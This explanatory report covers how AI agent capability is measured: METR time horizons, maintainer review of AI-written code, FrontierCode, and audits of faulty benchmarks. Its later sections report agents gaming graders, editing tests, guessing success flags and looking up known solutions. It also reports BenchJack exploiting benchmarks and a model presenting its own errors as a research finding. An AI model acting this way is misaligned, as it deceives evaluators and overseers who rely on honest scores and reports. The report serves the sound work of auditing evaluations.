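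In a more extreme example from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and said that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

The suite as a whole may also be easier for AI than ordinary work. Witkin points out that in the original study no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But a pass rate on messy tasks also depends on how long those tasks are. Kwa sees two other possible biases. Evaluators tend to build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. And developers can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so scores on such tasks will tend to overstate how well models do in practice.

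A task's length is not always a good measure of its difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the pay for a job did not correlate with the models' success. Pay should be a reasonable stand-in for hours of work, and Kwa does not know why there was no correlation. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of every choice in the analysis.

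### Curve fitting and the regularisation error

Capable models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds, although METR's curve predicts that they almost never will. If the predicted chance of such a failure was 0.1%, the failure adds log(0.001), or −6.9, to the total METR tries to maximise. If the predicted chance was 5%, it adds only −3.0. Fitting therefore produces a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks but also more successes on very long ones. As a result, METR's method underestimates the 80% horizon and overestimates the 50% horizon.

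This is why Opus 4.6 would have had a shorter 50% horizon if it had passed more of the short tasks. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Barry then tried several other ways of fitting the data. One gave all models' curves the same steepness, another capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, and a third averaged the success rate on tasks of similar length instead of using a formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

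To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The version with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each model, and the error this adds outweighs the benefit.

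Fithian and Drew Nguyen improved on the shared steepness by letting the curve bend to fit the data. Their two statistical models made better predictions on all 12 measures they used. AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes had the largest changes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

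Fithian and Nguyen also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's method therefore ranks models well and shows how far apart they are, even if the conversion to hours is unreliable in places. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could bend again for tasks longer than those in the suite.

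*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* takes the opposite view from Barry, arguing that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But Barry's simple averages include easy and hard tasks, and all of Barry's methods gave 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 within about a factor of 2 of each other. A tenfold error therefore seems unlikely on METR's own tasks.

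METR also made an outright mistake, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. Its program was supposed to find the curve that best matched the results, but it also subtracted a penalty for steepness, a technique called regularisation. It chose *h* and β to maximise

10 × (fit to the results) − β².

The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of the evidence comes from tasks well below its horizon. A shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. Becker's figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 presumably predates the correction.

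### Noise in the longest tasks

Errors in human times also make the best models' horizons too long on average, even if the errors are random. Some of the tasks with the longest listed times are very long, but others are there because METR happened to overestimate their times. The longest listed times therefore tend to be too high, and the tasks with those times largely determine the best models' horizons.

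Barry first limited the effect of overestimated task lengths by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks cannot fully explain the long horizons.

Barry then used SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds extra random errors to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon rises as the errors grow, and follows the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without errors. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. The method's estimates are very uncertain, since doubling the errors sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

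| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the regularisation fix | about 14.5 hours |
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

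Even the lowest figure is just inside the published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. But nearly all the changes Barry tried for Opus 4.6 lowered its horizon, so the 12-hour estimate on this suite is more likely too high than too low.

### Saturation and the cost of longer tasks

METR's suite is close to saturation, the point at which models solve so many of the tasks that the suite can no longer measure the limit of their ability. On an ordinary test, saturation makes scores bunch near the top. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a widely used set of questions on many subjects. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

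A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation widens the interval around the estimate. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly all the long tasks, many curves fit the results about equally well, and they reach a 50% success rate at very different task lengths. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

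In its progress report for February 2026, METR said it had to build much longer tasks. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. About half of the attempts in the original study failed. At that rate, three successful attempts would require about six people and cost around $48,000, and 20 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million before bonuses. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

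It is also unclear what a month-long task should look like. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others, and a person would normally get feedback from a manager. If an AI had a three-year horizon, Kwa asks, could it complete a three-year project with the same feedback, or with no help at all? METR can't answer this from its results because none of its tasks require the agent to exchange messages with a person.

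### Newer measurements

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, but it had not published horizons for some other recent models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues raises the limit with much longer tasks, but its full title says capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates. Errors in those estimates could make progress look faster or slower than it is, so Cunningham's concern about the 2025 results also applies to the new suite. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the addition of more creative tasks but said much more work was needed.

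METR has also started to study AI's effect inside a company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to Newsroom America, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. The pace of research is closer to what many people want to know than the length of a test task, but outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which important evidence was missing. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

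Evaluators could also compare AI with experts without converting the result into hours. A model and several human experts could each design experiments for the same research problem, and one coding agent could run all the experiments. The score would depend on how much computing power each needed to reach the same result.

Such a score could keep rising after models overtook people, so evaluators would not need longer and longer tasks. Using one coding agent would also separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. But the comparison would still depend on which experts took part, as METR's human times do.

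## Automatic tests compared with review by maintainers

METR's time horizons depend on what counts as success as well as on how long tasks take people. In most software tasks, success means passing automatic tests. But maintainers may reject code that passes every test, because other people will later have to read, extend and repair it.

In open-source projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, then merges it into the code or asks for revisions. METR has twice compared maintainers' standard for merging with automatic tests on the same AI-written code. Both times, far fewer submissions met the maintainers' standard than passed the tests.

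### A small trial on 18 tasks

In the earlier comparison, from August 2025, METR's *Research Update* used 15 tasks from stdlib-js, a large library of JavaScript functions, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' own developers had already completed these tasks in a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Each task took them between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a passage out of text without splitting emojis made of several characters.

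Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a basic harness and could not see the tests, which the human author of each change had written. It passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions, looking for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Submissions that passed the tests (4) | Submissions that failed (11) |
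|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

In this small sample, faults outside the main function, such as poor documentation or inadequate tests, were about as common in submissions that passed the automatic tests as in those that failed. In one of the four cases, the main function was also wrong, and the automatic tests did not detect it.

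METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing submissions fit to merge, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job, so the agent had done a good part of the work. However, the estimate seems to cover only the repairs, not the time spent reading the code to find the problems. METR's staff, who had not written the original changes, made the estimates by comparing each submission with the human version. METR calls these estimates very rough.

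Four passing submissions is also a very small sample. Even if half of all such submissions were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and formatting. An agent might do better in a project with looser rules.

### Maintainers review 296 AI submissions

For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR hired four active maintainers to review AI submissions for 95 of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with some faulty tests. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The submissions came from agents that Epoch AI had already run. Their five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and included Claude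 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

Of the 296 submissions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR's main analysis uses these and assumes that a maintainer would have rejected every submission that failed the tests. METR used the other 31 to check that assumption. They covered 27 issues, and a valid repair had failed the tests in only one of them. METR did not pick the 31 at random, but correcting for the error rate estimated from them barely changed the results.

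The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They could accept the change or request revisions and give the main reason for the request. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

Two of the conditions differed from ordinary review. The projects' automatic checks could not run on old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the submissions had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the submissions, since the agents had no instructions to write any. This probably helped the agents considerably, because all four passing submissions in the 2025 trial had too few tests.

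As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers differ.

### Measuring AI submissions against human ones

Because the reviewers turned down nearly a third of work that had been good enough for the real projects, their raw acceptance rate makes any contributor look worse. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

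normalised rate = model's acceptance rate / 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's submissions, its normalised rate is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accept its work half as often as human work. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks passed according to the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share accepted by maintainers. After normalisation the gap was 24.2 points. The underlying averages follow from these two figures. If *a* is the pass rate on the tests and *m* the raw acceptance rate, then

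*a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2.

Solving the pair gives *a* ≈ 58%, the share of tasks on which the agents passed the tests, and *m* ≈ 23%, the share on which these maintainers would have merged their work. The raw gap is better for predicting how many submissions such reviewers would accept, while the normalised gap is better for judging how far the agents fall short of human contributors, because it removes the share of rejections that human work also gets.

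METR's correction treats the human rate of 68% as exact, but that rate comes from only 47 changes, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. The normalised gap would be about 16 points if the human rate were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. The gap is therefore real, but METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty about its size.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Human contributors normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, and the 47 changes were the merged versions, while the agents' submissions were first attempts. Some maintainers may also have recognised a change that was already in their project, which would raise the human rate.

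Maintainers' strictness over details does not explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, which counted a submission as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' normalised scores were still only about half their test scores.

Some rejected submissions worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its fix did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

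The normalised gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear from the study whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

METR also converted the test results and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. For GPT-5, the horizons were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These horizons are much less reliable than those from METR's main suite, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths. The calculation also appears to use the maintainers' raw decisions. If so, a 50% success rate is a hard target, since maintainers accepted only 68% of the human work.

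### Whether the gap is growing

In METR's data, the models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their acceptance by maintainers, after normalisation. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero. If the difference held up, benchmarks would increasingly overstate how useful agents are. When METR kept only the best models available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than test scores.

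A gap measured in percentage points can also widen even if maintainers accept the same share of passing submissions as before. Suppose they always merge 40% of the submissions that pass. If a model passes the tests on 40% of tasks, they merge its work on 16%, a gap of 24 points. If a later model passes on 70%, they merge its work on 28%, a gap of 42 points. METR's figures fit this pattern. Its raw and normalised trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and raw acceptance by about 12.5, or 45% as much. Over the whole study, maintainers accepted about 39% as many submissions as the tests did. The data therefore show no sign that passing submissions were getting worse.

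METR calls the evidence for slower progress weak, and it does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, and METR thinks better prompts and harnesses could fix many of the problems with code quality and project rules. METR also noted in its 2025 trial that an agent that left out documentation might well add it when told to. Still, the two studies establish that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that an agent could deliver finished repairs for 60% of a project's issues.

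Feedback takes reviewers' time, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by people. A study that let agents revise their work would probably find a higher acceptance rate, but it would also have to count the hours maintainers spent giving feedback.

### What a merge says about the code

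Researchers could avoid hiring reviewers by counting how many AI submissions real projects merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of 1,059 pull requests from agents and 80% of 953 from people, which looks like the same gap METR found.

Most of this difference comes from who merged the changes. Many human contributors had permission to merge their own changes, while agents almost never merged theirs. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 35% is not a fair measure of the human work either, because it leaves out every change that a trusted developer merged alone. METR's blinded design avoids the problem because the same reviewers judged human and agent submissions, and no contributor could approve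 their own.

A merge also doesn't guarantee that the code does what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 merged changes meant to make a program faster. Eighteen did so by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 28 merged changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have shown that the change worked.

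In some projects, no person may have examined an agent's change closely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular projects. Among those with a recorded review, 59% had reviews only from other agents, and 10% had reviews only from people. These figures understate human review because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Still, a merge rate from such projects partly reflects AI systems approving each other's code.

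### FrontierCode and criteria written by maintainers

METR's method requires maintainers to review the work of every new model, and the newest model in its study was six months old at publication. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to make maintainers' judgement reusable. In its FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers write down once what they would require of a change to their project. Programs and language models then check each submission against those criteria.

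Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how this works. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks cover faults that METR's reviewers had to find by hand:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which rules out the kind of empty test that *Merged, Not Measured* found.
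- The change must stay within set limits on which files it touches and how much it adds.
- A language model reads the code and judges its style and design against written instructions.

In one task the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a condition for merging, so the submission failed.

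Such conditions are called blockers. A submission that misses a blocker scores zero. If it meets them all, its score is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies, including lesser ones such as readability. To guard against bad criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately poor solution and checks that a valid but unusual one isn't rejected.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps the method but makes the tasks harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers than those in version 1.0. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the instruction describes a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

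Every model that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version than on the old one, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from less than 11 points to nearly 28.

Two weeks later Anthropic reported a new high of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the model ran at its "Xhigh" effort setting, whereas Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1%, ran at medium. These published results therefore do not compare the models under equal conditions. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost far more per task than at Xhigh and scored lower.

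Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. Submissions that miss a blocker score zero and none can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of submissions must have met every blocker. If those submissions earned 80% of the available credit on average, they would make up 61% of all submissions.

Even the share that met every blocker only predicts what maintainers would decide, since no maintainer reads the model's work. The scores are also not normalised against human work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle cases that the original had missed. Some merged human changes might therefore fail FrontierCode too, just as METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the merged human changes they reviewed. The number that would fail is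 unknown, so 49.1% could be half of the human level or close to it.

Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info". Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

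*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) includes only tasks whose human solution passes the same grading as other submissions. Several graders score each submission on each dimension of engineering quality: 0 for a fault that should block a merge, 1 for acceptable work and 2 for clearly good work. A submission passes if its median total is at least 3 and no dimension gets a 0 from more than one grader. The human pass rate is therefore 100% by design, and the scores need no normalisation. However, this selection excludes tasks on which good reviewers disagree, which may be common in real projects.

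### Standards for more than code

A colleague's work can be unacceptable even when the code is good, for example if the colleague says that a test passed when it never ran. *sudo L7* (2026) presents a benchmark of 60 open-ended engineering tasks in which 54% of the 374 criteria that an agent must meet to pass do not concern whether the code works. Many of these concern checking one's work, communicating clearly or persisting with a problem. Truthful reporting is required to pass 48 of the 60 tasks, the same number that require working code.

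In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

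When GPT-6 Astra attempted a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have come away with a false conclusion, even if most of it was sound.

No task passed, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks were therefore ones that models had not yet mastered. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on these tasks in November, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that still none met the standard for employees.

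## Audits of faulty tasks and of agents that cheat

Maintainers reject much of the code that passes automatic tests. Weak tests are one of several faults that distort an agent's score. Some tasks are impossible, some scoring programs fail correct work, and some agents find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. Since 2025, researchers, companies and government testers have audited popular benchmarks and found such faults in most of them. Depending on the fault, the published score can be too high or too low.

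### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the evaluator wants to measure. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a pass if and only if it completed the task. A pass is evidence of skill only when both conditions hold. If either doesn't, the benchmark can pass agents that lack the skill or fail agents that have it.

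| Condition | Fault that makes scores too high | Fault that makes scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | An agent without the skill can complete the task by a shortcut | A broken tool or missing file makes the task impossible |
| Outcome validity | Weak tests pass a faulty repair | Strict tests fail a correct repair |

τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests, had a problem with task validity. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the agent should refuse and leave the booking alone. But an agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the booking alone, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

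Evaluators can catch this fault with little effort by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score beside the others. An agent that scored 60% on these airline tasks would beat the do-nothing agent by only 22 points.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. The effect on scores varied widely. An agent could score 100% on the freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer without finishing any of them. On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast low-level programs, incomplete tests raised scores by 31 percentage points. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, mistakes in matching text inflated scores by only 5.2%. Readers therefore need to know how much a flaw changes a benchmark's scores, as well as that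 the flaw exists.

Many items on the checklist are simple precautions. Benchmark developers should clear data left over from the previous task, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and write a program that solves each task to prove it can be solved. They should also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark then in development, they cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

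### An automated search for loopholes

Someone has to repeat a checklist audit for every new benchmark and every revision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this work with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The coding agent studies how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for eight classes of flaw, and builds an exploit to confirm any it finds. The classes include answers that the tested agent can access, poor separation between that agent and the scoring program, and scoring that relies on output the agent can alter. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

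BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. It got a near-perfect score on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

These results measure how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how far published scores are inflated. BenchJack is designed to break benchmarks, while an ordinary agent is told to fix a bug or find a web page and may never notice a benchmark's weakness. But some ordinary agents do notice. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers were copies of the accepted fix, which it had found in the project's history. If the model would otherwise have failed all those tasks, its score would have been about 61%.

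Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating between attacking a benchmark and fixing the flaws the attacks revealed. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, the share of tasks open to exploits fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. After at most three rounds, BenchJack could find no more exploits in WebArena or in OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop programs, though a stronger model might still find some.

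### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair a faulty benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to a problem, and kept 500. Developers then used the resulting benchmark as a standard measure of programming agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it in February 2026.

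The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame for the remaining failures. It picked out 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details that the description did not mention. In one case they required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
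- In 26, the tests checked for extra work. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected to audit. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems it did not select. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

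Most of these faults make models look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues misreport the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the tests. SWE-bench Verified does contain such tests. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of its problems without a correct repair, and that this made 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong.

OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests should be much more common among those than among problems in general. This may explain why OpenAI's finding also seems to conflict with METR's maintainer study, in which only one of 27 issues had a valid repair that failed the tests.

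GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen the answers in training. For one problem, the tests required a feature that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning contained information about that feature from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much. The test shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

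OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them to be broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the true share could be higher because the detailed review did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

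The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer.

Agents may often look up answers instead of solving the task. Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, surveys the evidence on cheating by AI models in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The survey cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved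 a known solution instead of working one out. OpenAI's check for memorisation could not have caught this, because an agent can look up an answer during the test without having seen it in training.

### CAISI's search for cheating in old transcripts

The American testing centre CAISI describes two categories of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that gives away the answer and that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count both as cheating because both exploit a gap between what evaluators want to measure and how they have built the task. On this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it has done anything wrong. The model's intent doesn't matter because, according to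 CAISI's *Background*, a score loses its meaning when a run goes against the evaluator's intent.

In late 2025, CAISI built a tool around a language model to search transcripts from its past evaluations for cheating. People then checked every case the tool reported in which the cheating had succeeded. The percentages below give the share of all runs in which the agent succeeded by cheating. They are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

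| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of runs | Models (number of cases, where known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Grader gaming | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

An average over several models can hide a problem with one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, and only o4-mini gamed the grader. It did so in 1% of its attempts, five times the average for the group. That rate could matter when comparing o4-mini with a model that has a similar score.

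CVE-Bench had a much higher rate because of how it scores success. The agent is supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability, but the scoring program checks for an effect on the target computer, such as a crash. Several models caused the effect by other means, often on the same few tasks. Its developers have since closed several of these loopholes.

CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret text that marks success on Cybench, some in most of their attempts at the tasks, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests at least once, but this didn't help them because the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring. The benchmarks' defences therefore account for much of the low rate of successful cheating. If a developer weakened those defences,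 many of the failed attempts could become passes.

CAISI's 0.1% rate of solution contamination on SWE-bench Verified is far below Cursor's 63% on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor's figure is a share of successes, not of all runs, and it comes from a newer model on a different benchmark. CAISI also had people confirm each case, whereas Cursor relied on a model's judgement. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap, but CAISI's low percentages are not a reliable estimate for agents in late 2026.

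### Attempts by newer models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts in its own hacking tests, using a narrower definition than CAISI's. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts a run as cheating if the agent goes outside the scope of the task or does something that the rules forbid. A language model read the transcripts, and AISI checked it against examples that people had identified. Every model had attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

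| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 17%, which includes the rates of the other two OpenAI models, so these results are weak evidence for how the three rank.

AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It knows of no successful cheating in its published results, though it can't rule out undetected cheating.

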